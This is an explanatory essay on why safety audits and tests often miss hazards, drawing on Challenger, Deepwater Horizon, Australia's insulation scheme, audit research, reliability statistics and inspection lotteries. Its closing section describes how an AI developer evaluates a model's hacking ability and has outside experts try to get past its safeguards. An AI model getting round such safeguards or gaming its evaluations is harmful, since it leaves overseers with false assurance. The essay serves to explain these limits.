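In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, an American army officer, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and described "practical drift", in which each group adapts the written procedures to its own work while assuming that other groups still follow them. This becomes dangerous when the groups have to work together. The permit system on Piper Alpha had drifted in a similar way. An auditor who reads only the procedures will miss practical drift, because the documents have not changed. At NASA, by contrast, the documents recorded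 each new level of acceptable damage, so a careful reader could have traced the change without watching anyone work.

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because engineers had good reasons for a false belief and nobody yet had the knowledge to correct it. A better audit would not help, since the auditor would rely on the same science. Challenger was not an epistemic accident, because Marshall's engineers had objected to the joint before the first flight. Columbia comes a little closer, since NASA had never tested what a piece of ramp foam would do to the front edge of a wing. But NASA could have run that test, and an auditor could have asked why it had not.

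### Objections to the idea

One complaint about the term "normalisation of deviance" is that people use it for almost any bad habit. In the Challenger case, Thiokol's engineers ran tests, calculated a margin and presented it for review, and this work made the damage look acceptable. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for American hospitals, misses much of what made the case disturbing. It describes a culture in which people minimised, explained away or "out-and-out dismissed" unwelcome test results.

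Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. This may mean that the process is common or that the definition is loose. They also apply the term to the 737 MAX, where it fits less well. Boeing relied on a poor assumption about pilots when it made the MCAS software more powerful, but it had not repeatedly seen the software misbehave in flight and judged this tolerable. An auditor who looks only for a history of accepted anomalies may therefore find normalisation but will miss an assumption that nobody has yet had occasion to test.

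A more serious objection is that the theory understates managers' responsibility. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Some of their choices were deliberate. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, told the Commission that he had decided not to take Thiokol's concerns about the cold to higher management, although his deputy had thought the programme manager should hear of them. The engineers at the teleconference had not come to see the cold as normal, and they objected, but people with more authority overruled them.

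Vaughan contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly trade safety for profit or speed. Her evidence against that model is strong for the years of reviews, when managers seem to have sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. It is weaker for the final night, though even then Mulloy may have believed what he said. In the chapter she wrote for the Columbia board, she discusses power, describing engineers who felt intimidated and managers who demanded more proof from engineers than from themselves. She also states that individuals remain responsible for their actions, but argues that replacing them will not fix an organisation that would lead their successors to make the same choices. Investigators who accept that argument still have to decide which individuals to hold responsible.

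Hindsight is the main obstacle to using the theory before an accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan replies in her chapter that a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded, whereas NASA's staff thought they understood the damage. They were also dealing with many other anomalies, most of which never destroyed a shuttle. When a fault could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle, as damaged wiring could, NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months.

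Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that case studies of disasters cannot show how often normalisation leads to failure. Engineers constantly revise their expectations as they gain experience, and many departures from an original design are harmless. An auditor in 1985 could not have known from a list of accepted anomalies alone which one would kill the crew. But the file on the booster joint contained a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches and a measurement of 0.171, and comparing them required no knowledge of the accident.

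## Why do checks that could find a hazard end up reassuring people?

A few hours before the Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, its crew tested whether oil and gas could enter the well. The readings indicated that they could. The crew discussed the readings, changed the test and decided the well was sound.

### The pressure tests on Deepwater Horizon

The crew had finished drilling BP's Macondo exploration well and were preparing to seal it and leave. Contractors had pumped cement to the bottom to keep out the high-pressure oil and gas in the surrounding rock. The weight of the drilling fluid had also been holding the oil and gas back, but the crew were about to remove much of that fluid. They needed to know whether the cement would hold without it.

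In a negative-pressure test, the crew let the pressure in the drill pipe, which runs from the rig down into the well, fall to zero. If the cement is holding, nothing flows out and the pressure stays at zero. A flow or a rise in pressure suggests that oil and gas are pushing in from the rock, so the well fails the test.

On the first attempt, as Rae and Alexander describe, the crew could not get the pressure down to zero, and it rose during the test. On the second and third attempts they reached zero, but the pressure rose again both times. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which pressure in the riser, the wide pipe around the drill pipe, was squeezing the drill pipe. If they had been right, they could have learned nothing about the cement from the readings. But nobody had known of such an effect before.

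The crew then ran the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that also leads into the well. This was a valid procedure, and BP had described it in its latest drilling permit. The pressure in the kill line stayed low, which the crew took as a pass, but the drill pipe was still at high pressure. Because both pipes led into the same well, the procedure made sense only if they were at the same pressure. Low pressure in the kill line could mean that the cement was holding or something had blocked the line, but the high pressure in the drill pipe was hard to explain if the cement was holding.

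Repeating a doubtful test is reasonable as long as people count every result. Suppose 90 per cent of sound wells pass a test and 10 per cent of leaking wells do. One pass is then nine times as likely from a sound well as from a leaking one. But if the attempts are independent, three failures followed by a pass are 81 times as likely from a leaking well. Someone who discards the three failures will therefore treat the test as evidence that the well is sound, when the full results are evidence that it leaks.

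A single flaw in the method could have spoiled every attempt on the rig, as the crew believed it had, so the attempts were not independent. A different method might have settled the question. A team had been on the rig, ready to run a cement bond log, which uses sound waves to examine the cement. BP had sent the team back to shore because a decision tree drawn up in advance did not call for the log. The tree was supposed to reflect risk, but it was too general to cover the conditions in this well.

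Those responsible had already explained away bad results from the cement by blaming the tests. Laboratory staff tested samples twice in February and twice in April, and the first three tests showed that the mixture was unstable. The fourth test finished only after the cement was in the well.

The crew's mistake is easier to understand because they had been told that earlier analyses were favourable, and they thought the test was routine. The American national commission on the spill concluded that poor communication had probably kept them from fully understanding the circumstances. It added that anyone running this test should expect that the well might leak.

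They had another barrier, the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed that should have sealed the well in an emergency. Analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of its control system alone. After the accident, investigators found that the blades had failed because the drill pipe had buckled, a possibility the assessment had not considered.

### How Rae and Alexander identified blind checks

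Rae and Alexander define a probatively blind activity as one that gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. To find examples in accident records, they looked for a specific activity, carried out at a particular time, that people expected to be informative but that didn't change the organisation's beliefs. They judged this by the beliefs of the people who made the important decisions, who were often not the people running the test.

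They applied these conditions to four cases: Deepwater Horizon, the loss of Columbia, the 787 battery failures and an Australian home insulation scheme. They listed every safety activity mentioned in official reports and supporting documents on each case, then looked for other reasons why each activity had not helped. They excluded activities that nobody had carried out, that nobody had expected to reveal the problem, or that had no connection with the accident. They also excluded activities that had changed people's minds but had not led to effective action. For example, if a manager believes an alarming audit report but does nothing about it, that is not probative blindness.

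This left 16 activities or groups of activities, in which Rae and Alexander saw four patterns:

- **The analysts miss the hazard or underrate it.** The 787's nail test is an example. The work looks like a proper analysis, so a reader has little reason to doubt it.
- **People blame a bad result on the test.** They may repeat the test until it gives a good result, adjust the analysis, or decide afterwards that the result was acceptable.
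- **Managers examine bad news more strictly than good news.** Psychologists call this motivated scepticism. Columbia's managers treated the engineers' worries about the foam strike in this way.
- **The analysts' doubts get lost.** Engineers may describe their result as uncertain, but the people above them hear only the answer.

Unchanged beliefs do not by themselves show that a test was blind, because a good pressure test on a sound well would also leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. A test is blind if a leak would not have changed anyone's mind. Investigators can judge this for Macondo because the well did leak. For an ordinary test, Rae and Alexander suggest finding out how often the activity leads to a significant change in design or operations. If it has led to none in ten years, the engineers may be very good or the activity may be unable to find their mistakes.

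The method has other limits. Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which existing accounts already treated beliefs about safety as important, so their cases show that probative blindness occurs, but not how common it is. They also accepted the investigators' explanations of cause at face value, and had to assume that people had acted reasonably on what they believed, because they could not tell an honest mistake from negligence by actions alone.

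### The Home Insulation Program

In February 2009, the Australian government announced that it would subsidise home insulation, partly to stimulate the economy during the global financial crisis. Many new firms and workers entered the trade. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. All were young men new to the industry who had too little training and supervision. Two died from electric shocks after installers used metal staples to fix reflective foil, which conducts electricity.

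At a meeting on 18 February 2009, before the programme started, industry representatives told officials about the risk of electrocution from foil and described deaths in New Zealand. The officials did not seek more information. Their risk workshops in March gave them another chance to consider the danger, but the risk register they completed on 9 April left out training, competence and workplace safety. Rae and Alexander call this "retrograde probative amnesia", because the officials apparently knew less about the danger after assessing the risks than before.

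The programme's auditors focused on financial fraud rather than hazards. Officials had originally worried about fraud in a broad sense that included incompetent installers and poor work, but the meaning narrowed as they summarised these worries for one another. Until October 2009, auditors inspected fewer than 1 per cent of installations and prioritised paperwork. A new auditor then carried out more technical inspections, but still concentrated on fraud and on whether homes were eligible.

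Looking for the wrong thing was probably a bigger problem than inspecting so few homes. Suppose one roof in 100 had dangerously stapled foil. An inspector who knew what to look for and climbed into 500 randomly chosen roofs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding no dangerous foil (0.99⁵⁰⁰). An audit of invoices would not reveal the staples even if it covered every home in Australia.

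The Deepwater Horizon crew had a test that could reveal the danger, and they explained away the result. The insulation auditors never had such a result, which makes their audits an awkward example of probative blindness, because Rae and Alexander exclude activities that nobody expected to reveal the problem. The audits qualify only if officials believed that checking for fraud would also deal with poor workmanship. The evidence is mixed, because some people at the meetings saw fraud and training as safety issues and others did not.

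Government briefings after the first death are a better example. In October 2009, officials told the responsible minister that foil posed an electrocution danger but recommended keeping it in the programme, where it remained for several months. They had also described the earlier workshops to the minister as a "comprehensive risk assessment". At the later Royal Commission, the department's staff said they had relied on the consultants, Minter Ellison, for expertise on the risks. Minter Ellison's representatives said they had only run the process and that the department was supposed to identify the risks.

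### Seven conditions that may cause blindness

Rae and Alexander propose seven conditions under which a check is likely to become blind. The examples below come from their four cases.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People already believe strongly that the system is safe | GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar battery cells in service, and none had gone into thermal runaway |
| Compliance replaces safety as the aim | BP followed its decision tree and sent the cement-log team ashore |
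| Success means finding no problems | Columbia's managers worried about how the foam strike would affect the case for later flights |
| Managers badly want certainty | Officials gave the Australian minister a reassuring account of their risk assessment |
| Staff lack the skill or tools for the job | The engineer who modelled Columbia's damage had used the software only twice before |
| Safety staff work apart from designers or operators | Nobody invited electricians to the insulation meetings |
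| It is hard to act on bad news | Officials thought the insulation programme's starting date of 1 July 2009 was non-negotiable |

The desire for certainty is the least obvious of these. Senior managers in all four cases had expressed concern about safety and asked for reassurance, and their staff supplied it. Managers who care about safety can therefore encourage false assurance by showing which answer they hope to hear. ISC's *Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021), a bulletin for the process industries, advises organisations to seek assurance about their operations rather than "reassurance that everything is ok".

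Rae and Alexander present the seven conditions as "cautious hypotheses" because they identified them with hindsight. They think that many, and perhaps most, organisations with safety-critical systems have some of these conditions. If so, finding one of them in a company is weak evidence that its checks miss hazards. To test the hypotheses, a researcher would have to see whether the conditions were less common around checks that did expose a hazard.

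### What investigators expect, and what auditors recommend

Accident investigators often write that a better audit would have revealed the danger. Hutchinson and colleagues identified nine kinds of audit failure from such statements. Besides missed dangers, the nine include misjudging how serious a threat is and leaving people confused about the audit's purpose and scope.

Such statements are weak because they describe an audit nobody carried out. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies how organisations handle incidents, argues that investigators who focus on what people did not do neglect why what those people did made sense at the time. An auditor who spent two days on permits and none on the relief valves may have had a good reason, such as a run of permit violations the month before.

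The American National Academies point out that hindsight can make a chain of events look too likely after an accident, but that the people who assessed it beforehand may have been too optimistic, for example by assuming that safety equipment would not fail and that everyone at risk would be warned. An investigator has to consider both errors.

*Audit masquerade*, another 2024 paper by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, avoids some of the problem of hindsight because it examines 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors asked companies to make after finding a fault. For the undersized relief valve, an auditor could ask the company to update its valve register or to fit a larger valve. Only the larger valve would directly make the vessel safer. On The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, Hutchinson discussed the weak connection between the audits and physical improvements to safety.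 He said some audits were "very poorly calibrated" for exploring daily work and operational risk.

A count of corrective actions can overstate or understate how much an audit improved safety. One request to replace a relief valve may prevent more harm than 50 corrections to forms, even though it adds only one to the count. But a correction to a form can also change physical work, such as when a revised procedure requires a technician to check that an isolation valve is open. If site staff fix a fault while the auditor is watching, it may never be counted.

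Hutchinson has worked as a national safety manager, and he said on the podcast that he took up the research after becoming disillusioned with how much safety work he had to do. Even so, his answer to whether audits improve the safety of work was "Possibly, but it depends."

### Rituals of verification

If auditors ask mostly for better documents, the reason may be what auditing requires. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known explanation in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). The book is about the rapid spread of auditing in Britain, from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management.

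In Power's account, governments increasingly set organisations broad goals and required them to show that they were controlling themselves. Auditors cannot watch all the work, so they check the organisation's system of control instead. They need records to do this, and the organisation therefore does work that leaves records. An experienced operator's spoken warning to a new one about a valve may do more for safety than a signed form, but the form is much easier to audit.

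According to Power, organisations can respond to auditing in two ways. They may keep the audited system separate from the real work, so that a small office produces documents for auditors and everyone else carries on as before. Or auditing may change the work itself, as people spend more time on whatever auditors count. Some shipping companies respond in the first way, buying standard safety management systems that are sure to satisfy auditors although many of the procedures do not suit their ships.

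Power called auditing a ritual, but he thought it accomplished something. An audit lets people trust an organisation they cannot inspect, and can do so even if they have little idea what the auditor checked. This helps explain why people keep relying on audits after they fail. When a company collapses after a clean audit, people tend to blame that auditor or ask for stricter audits, and seldom question how much an audit can reveal.

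Research on workplace safety supports part of this. In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, a study of safety auditing in South Australia, Blewett and O'Keeffe observed that famous failures of financial auditing seemed to have increased enthusiasm for audits, and argued that safety auditing had become a ritual too. Regulators may have less evidence for their methods than they assume. At a session published by Comcare, an Australian workplace-safety regulator, as *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, David Provan and Drew Rae asked what evidence people rely on when they regulate management systems to influence frontline work.

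The theory explains the growth of auditing better than it predicts what a particular audit will achieve. More auditing after a failure can be a ritual or a sensible fix. The new audit arrangements in Gujarat, for example, led plants to pollute less.

### Plans that nobody can test

The sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He called plans "fantasy documents" when they promise control over events the organisation has little or no experience of handling. His examples included plans to clean up enormous oil spills, evacuate the area around a nuclear power station and survive a nuclear war.

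Planners often make an emergency plan seem plausible by comparing the emergency with something familiar. A company that has recovered oil from a sheltered harbour can present cleaning up a huge spill in rough seas as the same job with more boats. Few people can show that this is wrong until such a spill happens. Until then, the plan helps persuade regulators and the public to trust the company to operate. The planners may believe the plan too, so they aren't necessarily lying.

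Clarke's term fits a plan for a catastrophe better than a routine maintenance procedure, which technicians can try out every month. Hutchinson's doctoral research on "fantasy planning" extends the idea to ordinary safety documents. Dunican, who interviewed him, describes fantasy planning as the false confidence that builds up around safety systems and plans. The extension is useful for a site's emergency plan that nobody has rehearsed, but less useful if people apply it to any document that turns out to be wrong, because a plan can be mistaken without being a fantasy.

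Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, describe how a safety document can let work begin when a contract or some other requirement would otherwise hold it up. If a contract forbids a builder from starting until the client has a safety plan, the builder can start once the client receives the plan, whether or not any worker reads it. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often documents are used this way.

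### What the paperwork is for

Physical safety can depend on paperwork more than its critics realize, because people who work different shifts or for different companies often have no other way to know what others have done. A few accurate words on a form might have alerted the night shift on Piper Alpha to the missing relief valve, or Boeing's inspectors to the missing door-plug bolts.

Records also make it possible to hold people responsible. Haddon-Cave could trace how the Nimrod's fire hazard had passed through the safety case because the hazard log was on file. Without it, he would have had to rely on what people remembered, or were willing to recall, several years later.

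Directors can also learn things from audits that they would not otherwise hear. Hospital boards have described internal audits as useful for identifying threats to patients and following up on improvements. Through interviews and site visits, auditors can notice signs of an unsafe culture or poor cooperation, though these signs often do not appear in the written report.

Holding staff accountable for what their records show can make those records less accurate. Hospital staff have misreported ward audit results when they expected to be punished for a poor score. Misreporting is less likely when the person filling in a permit knows that a colleague will rely on it an hour later. That person has much more reason to get it right than someone filling in a form that only an auditor will read.

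## How much should a clean audit lower an estimate of risk?

A director who reads a clean audit report has some reason to worry less about the site. How much less depends on how likely a serious hazard was before the audit, how often the auditors would miss one, and how often they pass a site that has none. Bayes' rule combines these figures into a revised estimate of the risk.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 sites, 100 have a particular serious hazard. Auditors find it at 60 of them and pass the other 40. They also pass 810 of the 900 sites without the hazard and wrongly fail the other 90. Of the 850 sites that pass, 40 have the hazard, so a pass lowers its probability from 10 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. A failed audit changes the estimate more, raising it to 40 per cent, because 60 of the 150 sites that fail have the hazard.

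Now suppose the auditors find the hazard at only 10 of the 100 dangerous sites. They pass 90 per cent of both the dangerous sites and the others, so a site that passes still has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The director has learned nothing from the pass, although the report may look the same as one from a more effective audit.

The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a site is dangerous after a pass are the odds before the audit multiplied by the ratio of a dangerous site's chance of passing to a safe site's. For the better auditors this ratio is 0.4/0.9, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 81. Someone who had heard about 80 hydrocarbon releases at a refinery in two years might reasonably start with even odds. A pass from the same auditors would change these to 4 to 9, which is still a probability of 31 per cent.

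An audit team may be good at finding one hazard and poor at finding another. If the auditors read only the maintenance files, a clean report should considerably lower the estimated risk that a relief valve is untested, but hardly lower the estimated risk that it is undersized.

Directors seldom know an auditor's detection rate. The researchers in Gujarat could learn how often auditors misreported emissions because other people measured the same chimneys, but few companies have a similar check on their safety auditors.

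### When a second audit adds little

Suppose a second team, as skilled as the first, examines the 850 sites that passed, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's. It will pass 16 of the 40 dangerous sites and 729 of the 810 others, so the probability that a site has the hazard after passing twice is about 2.1 per cent. If the second team only rereads the first team's report, it learns nothing new and the probability stays at 4.7 per cent.

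Many second reviews fall between these extremes. The FAA's review of the 787 battery, for example, relied on the same nail test as Boeing's.

Software engineers have studied a similar problem. Some safety-critical computers run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team from the same specification, and act on the majority's answer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the program runs every second and the errors are independent, the chance that two versions go wrong on the same run within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

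Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one reason. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

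Hazards probably also differ in difficulty. Suppose auditors find 95 per cent of the easy half and only 25 per cent of the hard half. The average is still 60 per cent, but two teams will both miss 28 per cent of the hazards, instead of the 16 per cent that independence would give. The probability of the hazard after two passes is then 3.7 per cent instead of 2.1 per cent. The hazards that remain are mostly hard ones, so a third team of the same kind would add even less.

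Repeated audits can lower the estimate only so far if the director doubts the auditors' method. Suppose the director thinks it equally likely that the method finds 60 per cent of such hazards or only 10 per cent. One pass lowers the probability from 10 per cent to 7.4 per cent. Ten passes by teams using the same method lower it to about 5.3 per cent, and further passes hardly change it. By then the director can be almost sure that the hazard is absent if the method is good, but has no protection if the method is bad.

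### Twenty years without a disaster

A company may add that the site has run for decades without a disaster. This is evidence too, and its weight is easy to calculate if disasters happen at a constant average rate.

If disasters occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). When λ is 3/T, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and it is lower at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

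For a refinery that has gone 20 years without an explosion, the upper bound is 0.15 explosions a year, or about one every seven years, which would be unacceptably dangerous.

Much safer systems would need failure-free records too long to collect. Civil aircraft designers commonly work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support this figure at 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, by Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, it still allows about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But their figures imply that the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time. Even with no failures, that record would show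 with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below three failures in 100 million hours, which is thirty times the limit.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, engineers would have to run one copy for more than a million years to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

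Common bugs appear first and the rest become steadily harder to find, so engineers who fix each bug and extrapolate from the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing time. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, a handful of fixes cut failures from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

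Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that if a system has run for some time without failing, a person who started with no opinion about it should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, that person should give it a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000 and only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000.

They admitted that engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, because they built it. But then most of the confidence comes from that prior belief, even if the engineers present the test as their evidence. In one example, engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and they test it for 1,000. To reach even odds after a perfect test, they must have already believed the chance was about 46 per cent, so the test raised their estimate by only about four percentage points.

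Assuming a constant rate often favors the company, because equipment ages and its work changes, as the Nimrod's did. A repair can also make a good record weaker evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who corrects a software fault may introduce a worse one, and can rule this out only by running the corrected program for a long time.

A record without a disaster can still contain plenty of evidence of danger. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger's final launch. Those 24 successes alone could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a loss rate as high as about one in eight flights. The damaged O-rings from those flights were much better evidence about the risk than the safe landings.

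### What other evidence can add

Engineers can test a steel vessel by filling it with water at a pressure well above anything it will meet in service. A vessel that survives will probably also survive lower pressures, as long as it does not corrode or crack, because the stress in the steel changes smoothly with the pressure. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity. A program can handle a million difficult inputs and fail on an ordinary-looking one, so engineers cannot test it at twice the normal load and count the difference as a safety margin.

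A good record with earlier products is useful evidence about a new one if they are similar. Suppose a company has used the same method for eight systems and all eight met their safety target. Under Littlewood and Strigini's simplest assumptions, the chance that the ninth will also meet it is (8+1)/(8+2), or 90 per cent, which still leaves a 1 in 10 chance that it won't. The calculation assumes that the ninth is the same kind of product, but nobody has a good measure of how alike two pieces of software are. It also assumes that the first eight are known to have met the target, which may take decades to establish.

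A mathematical proof can rule out particular faults, but the proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description of the system and its surroundings that it relies on may be wrong. A proof that the 737 MAX's software followed its specification would not have shown how pilots would react to the software.

These kinds of evidence are stronger together, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the improvement would not be dramatic. They saw more promise in designing a plant so that no single program has to be almost perfect. British nuclear guidance at the time allowed engineers to assume, at best, that safety-critical software would fail once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. Designers who wanted a lower risk had to add a separate safety mechanism.

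Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described two groups that disagreed with them. Some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults, because a demand for numbers tempts people to deceive themselves. Others accepted that nobody could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate and concluded that certifiers were right to approve software on the basis of good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence is useful because it lets people decide openly whether to accept the risk.

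Their argument is stronger. The numbers in such a calculation may be rough, but an engineer who refuses to estimate them still has to decide whether the system should go into service. By 2011, computers were fast enough to simulate very long tests, which removed part of the original difficulty. But the engineers then had to trust the simulator and the program that checked each answer.

### The audits nobody investigates

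Piper Alpha, Texas City and Brumadinho are famous because people died there. There is no public inquiry when an auditor notices a faulty alarm at a refinery, a technician replaces it and no accident follows.

Suppose managers at the 1,000 imaginary sites remove the hazard wherever auditors find it. This makes 60 of the 100 dangerous sites safe from that hazard, so every later disaster it causes will happen at one of the 40 that passed. Investigators will find a clean audit every time, just as they would if the auditors had caught 99 of the 100 hazards, or only one. A list of disasters after clean audits therefore cannot show how often auditors miss a hazard, though the details of each case can show how they missed it.

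Hindsight adds to the problem because, after an explosion, investigators know which of several thousand records to read. This makes the gauge that kept sticking at Buncefield look like an obvious warning. To judge how strong a warning it was, they would need to know how many depots had sticking gauges and never exploded.

National accident figures are also hard to interpret. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 New Zealanders died at work at about twice the Australian rate and seven times the British rate. She suggests that auditing may not have had its intended effect. But the figures do not distinguish audited companies from unaudited ones. New Zealand also modelled its safety law on those of Australia and Britain, so something other than the legal duty probably accounts for much of the gap.

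Selection can also make a safety programme look better than it is. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs voluntary programmes whose members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries. David Levine, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a congressional hearing that this proved little, because a company needs a below-average injury rate to join. He imagined 100 average companies that adopt a programme's methods, and supposed that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the companies have fewer injuries by luck. Only those can join, so the members appear to have improved.

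### What happened when inspectors chose sites by lottery

A fairer test compares workplaces inspected at random with similar ones that were not inspected. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 that inspectors had not visited. Each pair came from the same industry and region, and when several companies qualified as a match, the researchers picked the one closest in size.

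The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own safety logs. Inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to increase injuries when companies are only recording more of them.

Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected companies compared with those that were not inspected, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) testified that there was evidence the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business.

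The study was slightly weaker than the clinical trial Levine compared it to. According to the Department of Labor's review, the researchers did not know which companies had been in the lottery and lost, so they chose similar companies from all those without a recent inspection. A few of these might have won the lottery but never received a visit. The reviewers rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. They were reassured that injuries at the inspected and comparison companies had followed similar trends beforehand.

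The same researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, and this time they knew which workplaces had lost. According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the work, winning the lottery reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 per cent over about four years. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the winners, and the reduction at those workplaces was 4 per cent. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not firm.

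*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger figure of 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection. Part of the difference may arise because inspectors visited 24 per cent of the lottery's losers within the next three years anyway. Those visits would make the two groups more alike, and the 4 per cent estimate does not adjust for them.

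These were government inspectors who could impose penalties, so the results do not transfer directly to an auditor whom the company pays. Certification is closer to that case. OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety management standard on which the current international standard, ISO 45001, is based, required companies to adopt certain processes but did not set a limit on injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the largest certification bodies with official US injury data for 1995 to 2016.

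Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this difference from any effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with others that had seemed about as likely to seek certification, and compared changes in injuries. They estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

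The effect is larger than in either lottery, but the evidence for it is weaker because companies chose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose a new plant manager who cares about safety replaces the worst machines and applies for certification in the same year. Injuries will fall after the application, but the matching can't account for the new machines unless the data include them. This matters less to a customer choosing a supplier, because certified workplaces are safer on average whether certification caused the improvement or careful managers were more likely to seek it.

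### Fewer injuries and rare catastrophes

None of these studies measured whether inspections or certificates prevent explosions, dam failures or air crashes. A 20 per cent fall in injuries could come entirely from better handrails and lifting equipment, which would not have prevented the explosion at Texas City.

The benefits may extend further. An inspector's visit may lead a manager to repair a neglected alarm as well as a missing machine guard. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 manufacturers listed in the United States and found that safety performance improved after certification. The gains were greater in companies with more complex and tightly linked operations, the features that Perrow thought made accidents hard to prevent. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many disasters, if any, certification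 prevented.

Regulators who use injury rates to choose which sites to inspect may miss those with the greatest risk of catastrophe. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a University of Pennsylvania researcher warned that some companies with low rates report inaccurately, while others expose workers to dangerous conditions that have not yet caused grave harm. An undersized relief valve is one example of such a condition.

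A larger version of the California study would not solve this. Suppose each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Among 409 plants over five years, researchers should expect about 0.2 catastrophes, so they would probably see none in either group even if inspections halved the risk. They would have to follow each group for 400,000 plant-years to expect 40 catastrophes without inspections and 20 with them. They could instead count gas releases, which are much more common, but they would have to assume that a plant with fewer releases is also less likely to explode.

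## Why can an AI system pass its safety evaluations and still be hazardous?

An AI developer wants to know whether a new model could cause a catastrophe or help somebody cause one, but it cannot wait for enough catastrophes to measure the rate. It therefore uses indirect evidence, much as researchers count gas releases because explosions are too rare to count. The developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, and treats the results as evidence about the danger.

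### From test results to a release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, describes the steps between the tests and the release.

OpenAI starts by defining a threat. In cybersecurity, its highest level, "Critical", describes a model that can find flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches the level below, "High", OpenAI adds safeguards before releasing it.

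Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use tasks that stand in for the threat. GPT-5.5 solved hacking puzzles, attacked small simulated networks, and spent days looking for flaws in copies of widely used software. It succeeded in 14 of 15 simulated networks but never produced a complete working attack on the well-defended software, so OpenAI rated it High under its thresholds.

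That rating required safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran other software to block dangerous answers, and limited the most sensitive abilities to vetted users. Outside experts tried to get past these safeguards, OpenAI made changes, and an internal group concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

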